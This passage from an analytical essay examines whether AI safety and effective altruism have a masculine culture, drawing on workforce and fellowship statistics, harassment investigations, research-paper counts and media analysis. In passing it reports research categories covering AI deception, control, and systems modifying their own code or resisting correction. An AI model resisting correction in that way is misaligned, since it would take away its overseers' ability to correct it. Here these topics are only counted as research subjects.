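| New US hires into AI roles | 26% | Electronic Specifier |
| New US hires as "Member of Technical Staff" | 18% | Electronic Specifier |
| New US hires as "Head of AI" | 20% | Electronic Specifier |
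| Directors of private AI companies in California | 15% | Fortune |
| STEM workforce | 28.2% | World Economic Forum |

By these figures, effective altruism has about the same share of women as the AI industry, while the share among alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample is closer to that of the industry's executives and technical staff. More than 40% of the California companies have no women directors, so the criticism that AI safety is too male would apply at least as strongly to the people who build and sell AI.

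Computer science as a whole is a less useful comparison because women's share of the research varies widely between the subfields that Misa examined. Men make up roughly 80% of software engineers and physicists and 60% of mathematicians, and they are a large majority in academic philosophy, which supplied some of the early arguments about AI risk. AI ethics would be the most revealing comparison, because its researchers often have the same training as safety researchers but chose different problems. A fair comparison would count both fields the same way, for instance by estimating gender from the names on the papers that Roytburg and Miller sorted into safety and ethics.

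### What a random draw would produce

If 200 people joined a field by lottery from a pool that is 75% men, the expected number of men would be 200 × 0.75 = 150. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, would be the square root of 200 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 6. About 95% of such lotteries would fall within two standard deviations of the average, giving 138 to 162 men. The makeup of the pool and chance could therefore explain a field that is 69% to 81% men, even if the field had no special culture.

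The same arithmetic works for the real samples if one can decide which pool to compare them with. About 105 of AE Studio's 125 alignment researchers were men. A random draw of 125 people from everyone with an AI role at an AI company would include about 91 men, give or take 10, so the sample is more male than that pool. A draw of the same size from recent American hires with the title "Member of Technical Staff", which AI laboratories give to many researchers and engineers, would include about 103 men, give or take 9, and the sample is well within that range.

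Counting women instead of men gives a different result, because some of the researchers identified as neither. The sample had about 12 women, when a draw from the technical-staff pool would usually include at least 14. The LessWrong survey had about 21, when a draw from the same pool would usually include at least 23. These shortfalls are small, and both surveys relied on volunteers. The samples would make the field look more male than it is if women in the field spend less time on the forums or are less willing to fill in a long psychological questionnaire.

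By contrast, women were 31% of MATS applicants in 2026, slightly more than their share of AI roles at AI companies. This may be because MATS also takes applicants for policy and governance work.

If the field's gender balance matches that of the pool it recruits from, the imbalance arose earlier, perhaps at school or in computer science departments, where masculine norms may well have played a part. The choice of pool also needs explaining, since a field that wants to prevent disasters could recruit more people from public health, law or psychology. Cockburn's compositors had fought over a similar question of who should be let into the trade. In AE Studio's survey, women were slightly less likely than men to think that an alignment researcher needs a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering, and more likely to want the field to draw on other disciplines. But the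 sample included only about a dozen women, so the differences may be due to chance.

### Rejection and leaving

If AI safety had a culture of its own that disadvantaged women, there would be evidence beyond a lower share of women in the field than in the pool it recruits from. Selectors might reject women more often than men with similar records, or women might leave sooner than men.

Men and women who applied to the fellowship passed the mentors' bar at similar rates. Over four cohorts, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) passed. At the men's rate, about 81 women would have passed, four more than did. Women did better than men in two of the cohorts and worse in the other two. For summer 2026, MATS replaced separate decisions by each research group with a central review that hid some of the applicants' details, and the change made no clear difference to women's results.

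These figures are the best evidence so far on whether AI safety's gatekeepers are biased against women, and they show no sign of it. But samples of this size can't rule out a modest bias. The true gap in pass rates could be as large as about 2.4 percentage points in men's favour, which would matter when only 8% pass, or about 1.6 points in women's favour. The comparison also doesn't adjust for qualifications. If fewer women apply because only the strongest think it worthwhile, women could be held to a higher standard and still pass at the same rate as men.

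MATS (2026) also reports that research skills made up 50% of the score for applicants to its experimental research track in summer 2026, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. In three earlier cohorts, applicants' results on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows' work. This recalls the aptitude tests that employers once gave programmers, though the parallel is imperfect because mentors rated only applicants who got in. A test can fail to predict performance within such a narrow group even if it predicts it well across all applicants. The analysts recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

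They also found that a reference from an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind. This favours people who already know insiders, and would disadvantage women if they have fewer such contacts. The analysis does not cover whether they do.

Much less is known about who leaves. In effective altruism's survey, women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of people who joined long ago. The movement may have become better at recruiting women, or women may have been dropping out faster than men, leaving the older cohorts mostly male. The survey's organisers say the pattern fits either explanation. Some women say they left because of harassment, but their accounts cannot show how common this is.

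Women leave technical careers generally, so any rate at which they leave AI safety also needs to be compared with that wider rate. The World Economic Forum reports that women were 35.5% of STEM graduates in 2017 but 29.6% of those in STEM work a year later. If women left AI safety at the same pace, that would still be a problem, but not one specific to the field.

Cave had suggested that fields prizing raw brilliance have fewer women, and AE Studio's survey gives some evidence of how highly these communities value intelligence. AE Studio asked which single quality makes a person most effective. Both groups overestimated how many of their peers would choose high intelligence, the effective altruists by a factor of about 2.5. They underestimated how much their peers respected hard work, collaboration and getting on with people. A newcomer could therefore be put off by a reverence for brilliance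 that few members share. AE Studio did not survey people who had stayed away, so its results don't show whether this deters women in particular.

### The argument about deepfakes

Aavik, Jeff Hearn and colleagues, who study men and masculinities, support the agenda claim, about which dangers people study and fund, with the example of deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. In 2023, as OpenAI was preparing to announce a new version of GPT-4, more than twenty girls in Spain reported receiving sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. The scholars also cite a 2020 study by the company Sensity AI, which found that 96% of deepfake images were pornographic and that 99% of those showed women and girls.

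They connect the men who make such images with the men who run technology companies. They argue that affluent Western men have done most of the work of developing AI and have reproduced sexism in it. Other men then use the tools against women, often anonymously. In their view, worry about machine takeover leads people to neglect men's part in this harm. The scholars want regulation, public education and software that detects abusive images.

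The figures they cite show that women bear almost all of one serious harm from AI, but the link to existential risk is weaker. The argument appears in a short blog post that mentions takeover only at the start and does not measure how much attention either subject receives. A feminist might also find another explanation just as plausible. Police forces and technology platforms neglected the sexual abuse of women long before anyone warned about superintelligence. If they treat deepfakes the same way, men's power may well be the reason, and talk of machine takeover may have nothing to do with it.

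### What company rules and research papers leave out

An effect on institutions would be easier to document than an effect on conversation, and the leading AI companies have put some of their priorities in writing. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit the companies to adding safeguards if a model crosses one. *Whose Safety?* objects that most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, so a model that systematically disadvantaged Black people in housing, employment or the courts would not oblige the company to act.

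It names two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. These examples suggest that other companies could include such harms, and presumably sexual deepfakes as well. A company that leaves a harm out of its safety framework may still address it elsewhere, for instance in a usage policy that forbids sexual images of real people.

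*Whose Safety?* explains the omission with the ideas of the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argues that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he represented all human beings. On this account, people in AI safety call a danger catastrophic if it would reach him and bias if it mostly reaches others. Although the study measures only the treatment of race, Wynter's idea could equally explain the neglect of harms to women.

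To test the idea, the researchers wrote down three expectations and the results that would contradict them. They then used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, and in 2025 they overtook ethics papers, 1,282 to 1,213. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

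The coding rules make the difference between 11% and 78% look starker than it is. Catastrophic risk on its own did not count as harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could be coded as mentioning no harm to anyone. The definitions also put most work on social bias in the ethics category. The researchers acknowledge this second problem and add measures that don't depend on the categories, such as the vocabulary each abstract uses for racial harm.

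All three expectations held, but a simple division of labour would produce much the same results. Cancer journals publish little about heart disease, and nobody concludes that oncologists think heart patients are unimportant. The best reply in *Whose Safety?* is that safety methods themselves cause harm. Researchers have found that filters for toxic language, and some of the training meant to make models behave well, work badly for speakers of African American English. They published these findings as ethics research, although safety researchers use these techniques. A division of labour is harder to defend when one group's tools cause harm that another group has to discover.

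The study also offers mixed evidence on whether safety research has crowded out research on present harms. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the six years, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7%. But at the machine learning and language conferences, where most of the jobs and prestige are, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, while safety had reached 6.4%.

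Very little of the safety research is directly about AI takeover. Studies of how models work internally, attempts to make them misbehave, and methods for training them to follow human wishes make up 72% of the papers. Deception by AI systems, methods of controlling them, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Many people who study how models work internally do so because they fear losing control of them, but their results are also useful for present systems.

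*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review with a much wider definition of safety, reached a similar conclusion. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases, followed citations from influential papers, and selected 383 papers for close reading. The most common subject was noisy or unusual data, which can make a model fail. The least common of their eight types of risk was undesirable behaviour, such as a system modifying its own code or resisting correction. Their search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and they stopped collecting papers in November 2023. They also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where takeover is a much more common topic. The criticism that AI safety is obsessed with extinction fits the field's forums and open letters better than its conference papers.

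### Whether warnings of extinction distract the public

One version of the agenda claim is that news full of killer machines may lead ordinary people to stop worrying about biased algorithms and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

They assigned participants to four groups: one read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI, one read five about immediate risks, one read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large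 their impact would be. The first experiment took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not lower their rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the rise in the third was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

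One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051, against 0.05). The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Its margin of error includes a drop of about 0.2 points, roughly half the earlier one, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

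The experiments are limited because participants read five headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. Rating scales also let participants express alarm about everything, which is easier than choosing what to spend an evening reading about or which bill to ask a politician to support. Still, critics often claimed only that talk of doom makes people forget present harms, and the evidence is against that claim.

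Some readers have drawn broader conclusions from the result. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes more narrowly that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

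### Money and research posts

The review rightly separates these questions. People can become more worried about two dangers at once, but a university with one vacancy has to choose between a specialist in AI takeover and a specialist in online abuse. A few donors and officials also make most such choices, and a survey of the public does not measure how they decide.

Even if budgets are fixed, money given to AI safety does not necessarily come at the expense of AI ethics. Suppose a donor who fears extinction gives $10 million to AI safety. Research on present harms loses $10 million if the donor would otherwise have funded audits of hiring software, but it loses nothing if the money would have gone to pandemic preparedness. Determining whether there was a loss therefore requires knowing what donors would otherwise have funded, which the total each field receives does not show.

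The acknowledgements in published papers give some support to Gebru's argument that research priorities follow funding. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, appears in 120 of the roughly 2,300 AI safety papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and summer 2026. The next largest philanthropic fund appears in ten. A single foundation this prominent could easily influence which subjects flourish.

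But only about 600 of those papers have a traceable link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, and the proportion has been falling, to 150 out of 954 in 2026. The method misses some links, and much specialist work never reaches a conference. Even so, most of the recent growth has come from researchers with no visible connection to effective altruist money. They may have taken up the subject because that money had made it fashionable, or because language models suddenly worked.

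AE Studio's results suggest that donors and ordinary members of effective altruism have different priorities. The members in its sample thought global health and animal welfare more promising than work on AI. They rated existential risks, including AI, at 3.84 out of 5, but expected their fellow members to rate them at 4.43. The company observes that actual spending is closer to the priorities members expected of each other than to the ones they reported, and suggests that large funders such as Open Philanthropy care more about existential risk than most members do. The sample excluded technical alignment researchers, who would have raised the rating for AI. If the company is right, though, recruiting more women into the movement would do little to change its spending, because members don't control the money, and researchers would need to study the few dozen donors and grantmakers who do.

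These decisions matter more because safety and ethics researchers are separated, as Roytburg and Miller found. Money that enters one field is therefore unlikely to reach the other through joint projects.

### Whether women in the field choose other problems

The agenda claim also predicts that a field with more women would study different things. MATS asked applicants to two of its programmes in 2024 and early 2025 about their research interests, and 719 of them gave a gender. Compared with women, men were most drawn to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out step by step what happens inside a neural network. Compared with men, women were most drawn to AI governance, and they were also more interested in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with people and one another.

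AE Studio found that, among alignment researchers, women were slightly less likely than men to think of alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. In the 2024 effective altruism survey, more men planned careers in research or in earning money to donate, and more women planned to build organisations and communities or to work in communication. In surveys of AI experts, women and men also differ in some of their worries.

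If more women joined AI safety and had the same preferences, the field would probably do more work on governance and less on the insides of neural networks. This gives the agenda claim some support, but the field would still be trying to prevent a catastrophe rather than studying deepfakes or discrimination. Everyone who applied to MATS had already chosen AI safety, so their answers can't show what the women who never applied would have wanted to study.

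The differences may also come from people's fields of study rather than directly from gender. Most people in software engineering and physics are men, and those fields lead naturally to interpretability. Women are about 60% of people in the humanities, which lead more naturally to governance. Comparing women and men with the same degree would show how much of the difference remains.

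## Testimony and reporting about conduct in these communities

Since late 2022, women in effective altruism, the rationalist community and the Bay Area's AI scene have publicly described sexual harassment, pressure to enter relationships, and hostility towards women who complained. Investigators have confirmed some of these accounts, while others remain allegations that the accused men deny.

### The 2023 investigations

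Keerthana Gopalakrishnan discovered effective altruism as a student in India and later moved to San Francisco, where she volunteered at the movement's conferences. In November 2022 she wrote on its forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women and that men mostly controlled access to funding and opportunities. One commenter called the post "bigoted" against polyamorous people. Another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment", meaning it would make it harder for members to think clearly. She took the post down.

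TIME told her story in an investigation published on 3 February 2023. Its reporter interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women said they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, much of it in the Bay Area. The magazine checked their accounts with other people involved and with friends they had told soon afterwards, and against messages and documents from the time.

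Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, said that in 2018, when she was 22 and still in college, a prominent man in her field talked to her over dinner about the benefits of sexual relationships between older men and very young women. He was nearly twice her age, and she felt that he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had told her about the dinner. This confirmation makes it unlikely that Joseph invented the story later, but the roommate was not at the dinner and could not confirm firsthand what the man said.

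The article's most detailed case concerned a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021, a former girlfriend of the house's male co-leader accused him of sexual misconduct. The woman who ran the house with him said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both accusations and later stepped down as co-leader. The police confirmed that the women had filed reports but gave no details.

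The residents discussed the accusations in a shared document. One of them estimated that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and concluded that the chance of living with such a person was between 27% and 96%. The arithmetic is right for a house of about 31 people (1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 0.27 and 1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96), but it gives the chance that at least one resident of any house that size has committed an assault. The residents had to decide what to do about a man whom two women had accused, and the calculation ignored those accusations.

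Bloomberg's March 2023 investigation drew on interviews with eight women and paid more attention to people who worried about AI. One woman said a rationalist had introduced her to another man as "perfect ratbait". She had also heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders. When she asked about them, her peers dismissed them as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later dated an AI researcher, accused him of sexual misconduct and went to the police. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same women, so adding their totals could count some women twice.

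At least one woman who had spoken to TIME was unhappy with the coverage. Writing as Lucretia, she later posted her story on the Effective Altruism Forum "without media distortions", but she did not withdraw her allegations.

### What the movement's own investigation found

A few days after the TIME article, a Vox writer who belonged to the movement asked in Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023) whether effective altruism could police itself. One of the allegations in the TIME article soon tested whether it could. A woman said that an influential man, whose role included steering promising students towards jobs, had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She said she then found that she was expected to stay in his home, where he made a sexual remark to her.

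TIME's passage did not name Owen Cotton-Barratt. He responded to questions about it in *A statement and an apology* (2023) and resigned from the British board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. The charity's British and American boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate and published their conclusions the following year.

The boards of Effective Ventures confirmed that the magazine had been describing Cotton-Barratt. They found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them were upset by it. They also found that he had continued after a colleague told him this was inappropriate, and that in at least one case he had kept trying to contact a woman after she asked him to stop. He said the last finding confused him. The boards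 banned him from the charity's activities for two years. Cotton-Barratt called the overall impression "broadly accurate" and said his actions had been wrong and harmful.

The boards also criticised the Community Health team, which handles complaints for the Centre. Julia Wise, who dealt with the reports about Cotton-Barratt, was a friend of his. The boards found no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, but the team had no rule for passing such a case to someone else or for deciding when to tell the boards. Wise learned of the incident in 2021 but alerted the full boards only after the article appeared. She apologised and said she should have sought a second opinion.

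In the discussion below the boards' statement, one man who had worked with Cotton-Barratt wrote that Cotton-Barratt did not fit the pattern of a manipulative abuser. A woman replied that this was weak evidence, because a man who charms his male colleagues can still harass women. Another reader thought a colleague's judgement should count for something. Much of the testimony, both favourable and unfavourable, has the same problem, since a person may behave differently towards someone who has power over his career and someone who does not.

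### The 2026 complaint

In February 2026, Frances, who had organised the movement's main conferences for the Centre for Effective Altruism, published *CEA's response to sexual harassment*. She had been raped in 2024, unrelated to her work. That November a male colleague wrote a document that described the rape, speculated about her mental health, and discussed the two times he had asked her out. He sent it to human resources, the chief executive and three others. At least 11 people at an organisation of about 50 eventually had access to it.

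Frances found out because one of the recipients told her privately. She says for nine months no one in charge acted to protect her. She complained formally in August 2025, and in October an outside lawyer concluded that the document was harassment. The Centre ordered the two not to contact each other but let him keep working in the same office and attending the same events. Staff suggested separate walking routes and mealtimes. Frances resigned and appealed to the board.

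A second outside investigator concluded that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act, and that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. By the end of the appeal, the colleague had left and the Centre had hired an experienced human resources manager. It paid Frances a settlement and did not ask her to keep quiet. She doesn't know whether the investigator's report persuaded the leaders or they acted because she had said she would publish her story.

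The Centre's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, replied below her post. He apologised, accepted that he and others had caused her real harm, and said that the Centre should have investigated without waiting for her to complain. He explained that staff had focused on handling the document confidentially because it was mainly a complaint about a colleague's behaviour. Frances answered that the document was hardly confidential, since its author had already sent it to five people. One reader defended part of the Centre's conduct, arguing that managers and lawyers needed to see the document to assess it.

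Neither investigator was a court, and the public knows their findings mainly through Frances's account. But Robinson did not dispute the findings and admitted serious mistakes, so Frances's central claims have much stronger support than most of the 2023 allegations. Her explanations for what happened, which include sexism and cowardice, are her own interpretation.

### Why witnesses think it happens

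Many of the witnesses blame the overlap between work, housing and dating. Gopalakrishnan told TIME that men at informal gatherings had tried three times in one year to persuade her to join their polyamorous relationships, and had shamed or pressured her when she refused. Another woman said that as an undergraduate she met a man with senior roles at two of the movement's organisations at a conference where he was speaking, and that he soon suggested she join his relationship. TIME notes that many women in the movement happily choose polyamory. The specific complaint is that men with influence over careers used social and sometimes professional events to find partners.

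Dependence on a few funders and employers makes this harder to resist or report. Many of TIME's witnesses asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations control the best positions. A woman who offends an ordinary employer can usually apply to its competitors, but someone who wants to work on AI risk may need the approval of a few funders who know each other well. Such dependence could expose men to pressure too, but most members of these communities are men, and according to Gopalakrishnan men also control most of the money.

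Several women also object to the prestige that members give to detached reasoning. "You're used to overriding these gut feelings because they're not rational," Gopalakrishnan said. A woman who says that an encounter frightened her may have to argue that her fear was rational. In a comment on *Effective Altruism (and the adjacent communities) has a Sexism problem* (AbsurdlyMax, 2026), a woman described self-declared rationalists who argue that women are less intelligent and, if she disagrees, treat that as proof that she cannot think freely.

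AbsurdlyMax, a man who belongs to the movement, says that other members often excuse harassment by asking whether the perpetrator was autistic or meant well, but that nobody asked such questions when he described harms others had done to him. Judging men's and women's complaints by different standards would be direct evidence for the culture claim, but one man's experience cannot establish that members do this.

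Robinson's organisation, the Centre, made a similar argument about openness, telling the second investigator that its employees could be unusually frank with their managers. The investigator did not accept this as an excuse, and Frances pointed out that her own team was just as open without anyone harassing her. A norm of candour can make it harder for a manager to notice that an employee has gone too far, but it doesn't explain why 11 people read such a document and none of them formally reported it.

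The last common explanation is that the communities handle complaints informally. The residents of the San Francisco house brought in a mediator known in the community for such work. Both women thought she doubted the accuser, and one said the mediator advised them never to go to the police. The mediator told TIME that they had misrepresented her words, that she believed the women, and that involving the police can retraumatise victims. Months before these accusations, Wise (2021), in *Mediation for bullying, sexual harassment and other community problems*, had warned organisers that people disagree about using mediation where one side has much more power. Wise thought face-to-face mediation was sometimes inappropriate.

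Reporting is informal partly because anyone can call themselves an effective altruist and no one can expel them from the movement. In *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, Wise (2022) describes trying to protect members while being fair to the people they accuse, which she calls a tricky balance. Her team can ban someone from the Centre for Effective Altruism's conferences, but it has no power over parties in private homes.

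### How common misconduct is

The number of public accounts is weak evidence of how common harassment is, because it also depends on how many people speak up. Suppose two communities each have 2,000 women. In the first, men harass 200 of them in a year and 5% report it, which produces 10 reports. In the second, men harass 40 and half of them report it, which produces 20. The second community has twice as many reports, but a fifth as many women were harassed there. Likewise, the seven women who spoke to TIME could be half of all those with such experiences in the movement, or one in fifty.

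Young (2026), in *EA sexual harassment*, tried to estimate the yearly rate of sexual misconduct in effective altruism. The Community Health team had handled about 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021, and Young judged from short summaries that three to six of them clearly involved sexual misconduct. Dividing these by an estimated 4,700 to 10,000 members gives a rate of 0.03% to 0.13%. Harvard, Stanford and MIT record disclosures equal to 0.6% to 2% of their students and staff each year, so Young saw no good evidence that effective altruism was unusually bad.

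The comparison has several weaknesses. Students spend most of the year at their university, while many effective altruists attend only a few events. American universities also require many staff to pass on any report they hear, which raises the number of disclosures. Effective altruism has a smaller share of women than a typical university. If all the complainants were women, the movement's rate would be roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of its women and the universities' rates would about double, so the gap would narrow but not disappear.

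Low reporting could account for the rest. In the replies to *EA sexual harassment*, a woman who had attended about ten of the movement's conferences said men had made advances at more than half of them, for example by sending flirtatious messages on the conference app or by turning meetings into questions about her "type". She could not recall this happening at any of about 20 other professional conferences. She reported none of it, partly because she wasn't sure what the rules were in a community that is both social and professional. This is one person's memory, and she thinks things have improved, but comparing the same woman's experience in two settings avoids many of the problems with comparing different groups.

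Other members have had the opposite experience. A commenter who works in Washington wrote that groping by drunken older men is a normal part of work events there. When someone behaved similarly at an AI policy event connected to effective altruism, the organisers responded far better than the commenter expected from the industry. Young suggests that a community may produce more public accounts because it takes complaints seriously, citing Durham University. After Durham made sexual assault easier to report, it rose to or near the top of the British rankings for reported assaults.

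Surveys avoid some of these problems because they include people who never complained. A 2018 survey of readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, included questions about sexual harassment. Among women who identified as effective altruists, 18% said that someone had sexually harassed them at work, compared with 20% of other women. Outside work the figures were 57% and 61%. Only 99 of the women were effective altruists, so their true rate at work could be anywhere from about 11 percentage points lower than other women's to about 7 points higher. The questions also covered women's whole lives, so some of the harassment may have happened before they had heard of the movement.

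In California, where members were more likely to work and socialise together, women who were effective altruists reported more harassment than the other women. The effective altruists were also younger and more often polyamorous or bisexual. The difference remained after adjusting for sexuality and polyamory, but the analysis did not adjust for age, and the groups were very small.

Better data may exist. The Community Health team began a project in 2023 on the experiences of women and gender minorities, and conducted about 40 interviews. That December, *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023) invited members to take a separate survey on sexual harassment and gender. Young looked for results from the interviews and found none, and the survey's results do not seem to be public either. The movement's general survey has asked members how satisfied they are,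 but *EA Survey 2022* warns that there is no obvious community to compare the answers with. Those answers would also miss women who had already left in frustration.

### Silicon Valley for comparison

The best-known figures on harassment in Silicon Valley come from a survey called "Elephant in the Valley". Trae Vassallo, a former venture capitalist, helped create it after testifying in Ellen Pao's discrimination case against the investment firm Kleiner Perkins. According to Fortune (2016), so many women approached her with similar stories after her testimony that she wanted to measure the problem.

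More than 200 women, mostly based in the Bay Area, answered a survey. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) reports that 60% had faced unwanted sexual advances and that a third had feared for their safety at some point. Two-thirds felt excluded from important networking opportunities. International Business Times adds that 65% of the women who had received advances said they had received them from a superior, and that 39% kept quiet because they feared for their careers.

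The newspaper concluded that more than half of all women in technology had experienced sexual harassment, which goes beyond the evidence. The respondents were senior women, who had had more years in which to experience harassment, and women who had been harassed had more reason to respond. A 2018 survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, has a clearer scope. Fortune (2018) reports that 19 of 88 women described inappropriate behaviour by investors, including sexual overtures, coercion and unwanted contact.

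| Group | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 0.03–0.13% a year | Reports of sexual misconduct to the Community Health team | Young |
| Harvard, Stanford and MIT | 0.6–2% a year | Disclosures to university offices | Young |
| Women in American workplaces | 35% | Harassment over a career | Young |
| Senior women, mostly in the Bay Area | 60% | Unwanted sexual advances | Stanford Graduate School of Business |
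| Women founders backed by Y Combinator | 22% | Inappropriate behaviour by investors | Fortune |

The figures for reports are far lower than those from surveys, mostly because they measure different things. None of them can be used to rank effective altruism fairly against technology firms. The firms do, however, offer a precedent for the mechanisms witnesses describe. A founder who needs an investor's money is in much the same position as a researcher who needs a grant, and both may decide that complaining is too risky.

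Wise asked TIME how anyone could distinguish a problem with the community from "a Bay Area problem". In Connell and Messerschmidt's terms, the masculine norms involved may be regional rather than local. If so, the claim about culture could be true of AI safety but not specific to it, and reforming one charity's policies would have a limited effect.

Frances thinks members spend too much time on such comparisons. She wrote in reply to Young that, as an event organiser, she would rather make her events safer than prove that they were no worse than average. This is a good practical point, since harassment needs fixing whether or not it is more common elsewhere. But critics who say that AI safety has an especially masculine culture are making a comparison, and they need evidence about other groups to support it. In 2025, Frances wrote in *On sexism in the effective altruism community* that she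 did not think the movement was particularly sexist, but by May 2026 she was no longer sure.

### Testimony and the culture claim

Responses to women's complaints are more relevant evidence of whether a culture honours masculine conduct than harassment alone, because harassment also occurs in organisations that despise and punish it. Commenters treated Gopalakrishnan's post as a threat to clear thinking, and peers told Bloomberg's witness that the men's behaviour mattered little compared with the end of the world. In both cases, people used values the community honours to lower a woman's standing or protect a man's. Monica Leas, who worked on the Silicon Valley survey, described a similar pressure among investors. She told Stanford that women kept quiet because complaining would suggest they weren't tough enough for an "alpha-male business".

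These accounts support the claim about culture for parts of effective altruism and the Bay Area scene, at least during the years they describe. There is less evidence about AI safety itself. Some witnesses and some of the accused worked on AI, but the Centre for Effective Altruism mainly does community building, and many AI safety researchers have never lived in a shared house in San Francisco.

Some critics try to draw a larger conclusion from the testimony. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) responds to a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Duncan argues that judging the warning requires understanding the people who give it, who have friendships, funding ties and sexual relationships within the institutions asking for public trust. Such ties are a good reason for outsiders to check those institutions, and for caution about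 counting the agreement of close friends as independent opinions. But the women who spoke to TIME and Bloomberg described how men had treated them, and their accounts contain no evidence about whether people can keep control of advanced AI.

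## What close readings of writing about AI risk have found

Critics have also looked for masculinity in what people write and say about AI risk. Wording can show whose authority a writer relies on, which comparisons they readily make and which harms they leave out. Wording is weaker evidence of motive, as Cohn warned in her study of nuclear strategists. Several of the best-known readings are mainly about race, wealth and moral philosophy rather than gender.

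### Fairclough's three steps

Critical discourse analysis is a method of close reading that asks how a text's wording reflects and supports relations of power. The British linguist Norman Fairclough developed a widely used version with three steps:

1. Description: the analyst examines the vocabulary, grammar and metaphors of the text.
2. Interpretation: the analyst asks how people produced, distributed and read it, including which newspaper printed it and whom the reporter quoted.
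3. Explanation: the analyst relates the text to the society around it and asks whose interests the wording serves.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory "closed with the loss of 400 jobs". An analyst describing the text would notice that it doesn't say who closed the factory. When interpreting it, the analyst might find that the reporter had copied the phrase from the owner's press release. The explanation might be that such phrases suit owners because they make layoffs seem like natural events.

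The analyst's judgement matters more with each step. Anyone can check that a sentence leaves out the owner, but two careful readers could disagree about whose interests the omission serves. People who use the method don't usually claim to be neutral. Many think that research always reflects the researcher's place in society, and they openly side with disadvantaged groups. This can help them notice things that ordinary newspaper readers take for granted, but it can also lead them to find what they expected.

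### Five newspaper articles

In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Andrea Horváthová (2025) used Fairclough's method to study how British newspapers presented AI as an existential risk and who was promoting the idea. She searched a newspaper database for the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found 423 articles. After she removed accidental keyword matches, 196 articles from 33 newspapers remained. Most of them mentioned existential risk only in passing.

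She grouped the articles by newspaper, political leaning and theme, and picked examples until new ones seemed to add nothing. This left five:

- a long Daily Mail feature asking whether AI could destroy humanity
- a short report in the Independent under the headline "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn"
- a Guardian opinion piece that dismissed talk of extinction as silly and a distraction
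- a Times article in which two Oxford professors proposed six ways to contain AI
- a Herald article on what AI might mean for Scottish politics

In her reading of the Independent's report, she first describes the text, pointing to the comparison with nuclear war and to a source who wanted AI systems to be "aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", as if they were people. She then interprets it, noting that the reporter had written more on the subject than anyone else in her collection and had relied on prominent figures such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Her explanation is that technology leaders have great influence over public opinion and policy, and that the reporter passed on their warning without asking what they stood to gain from it.

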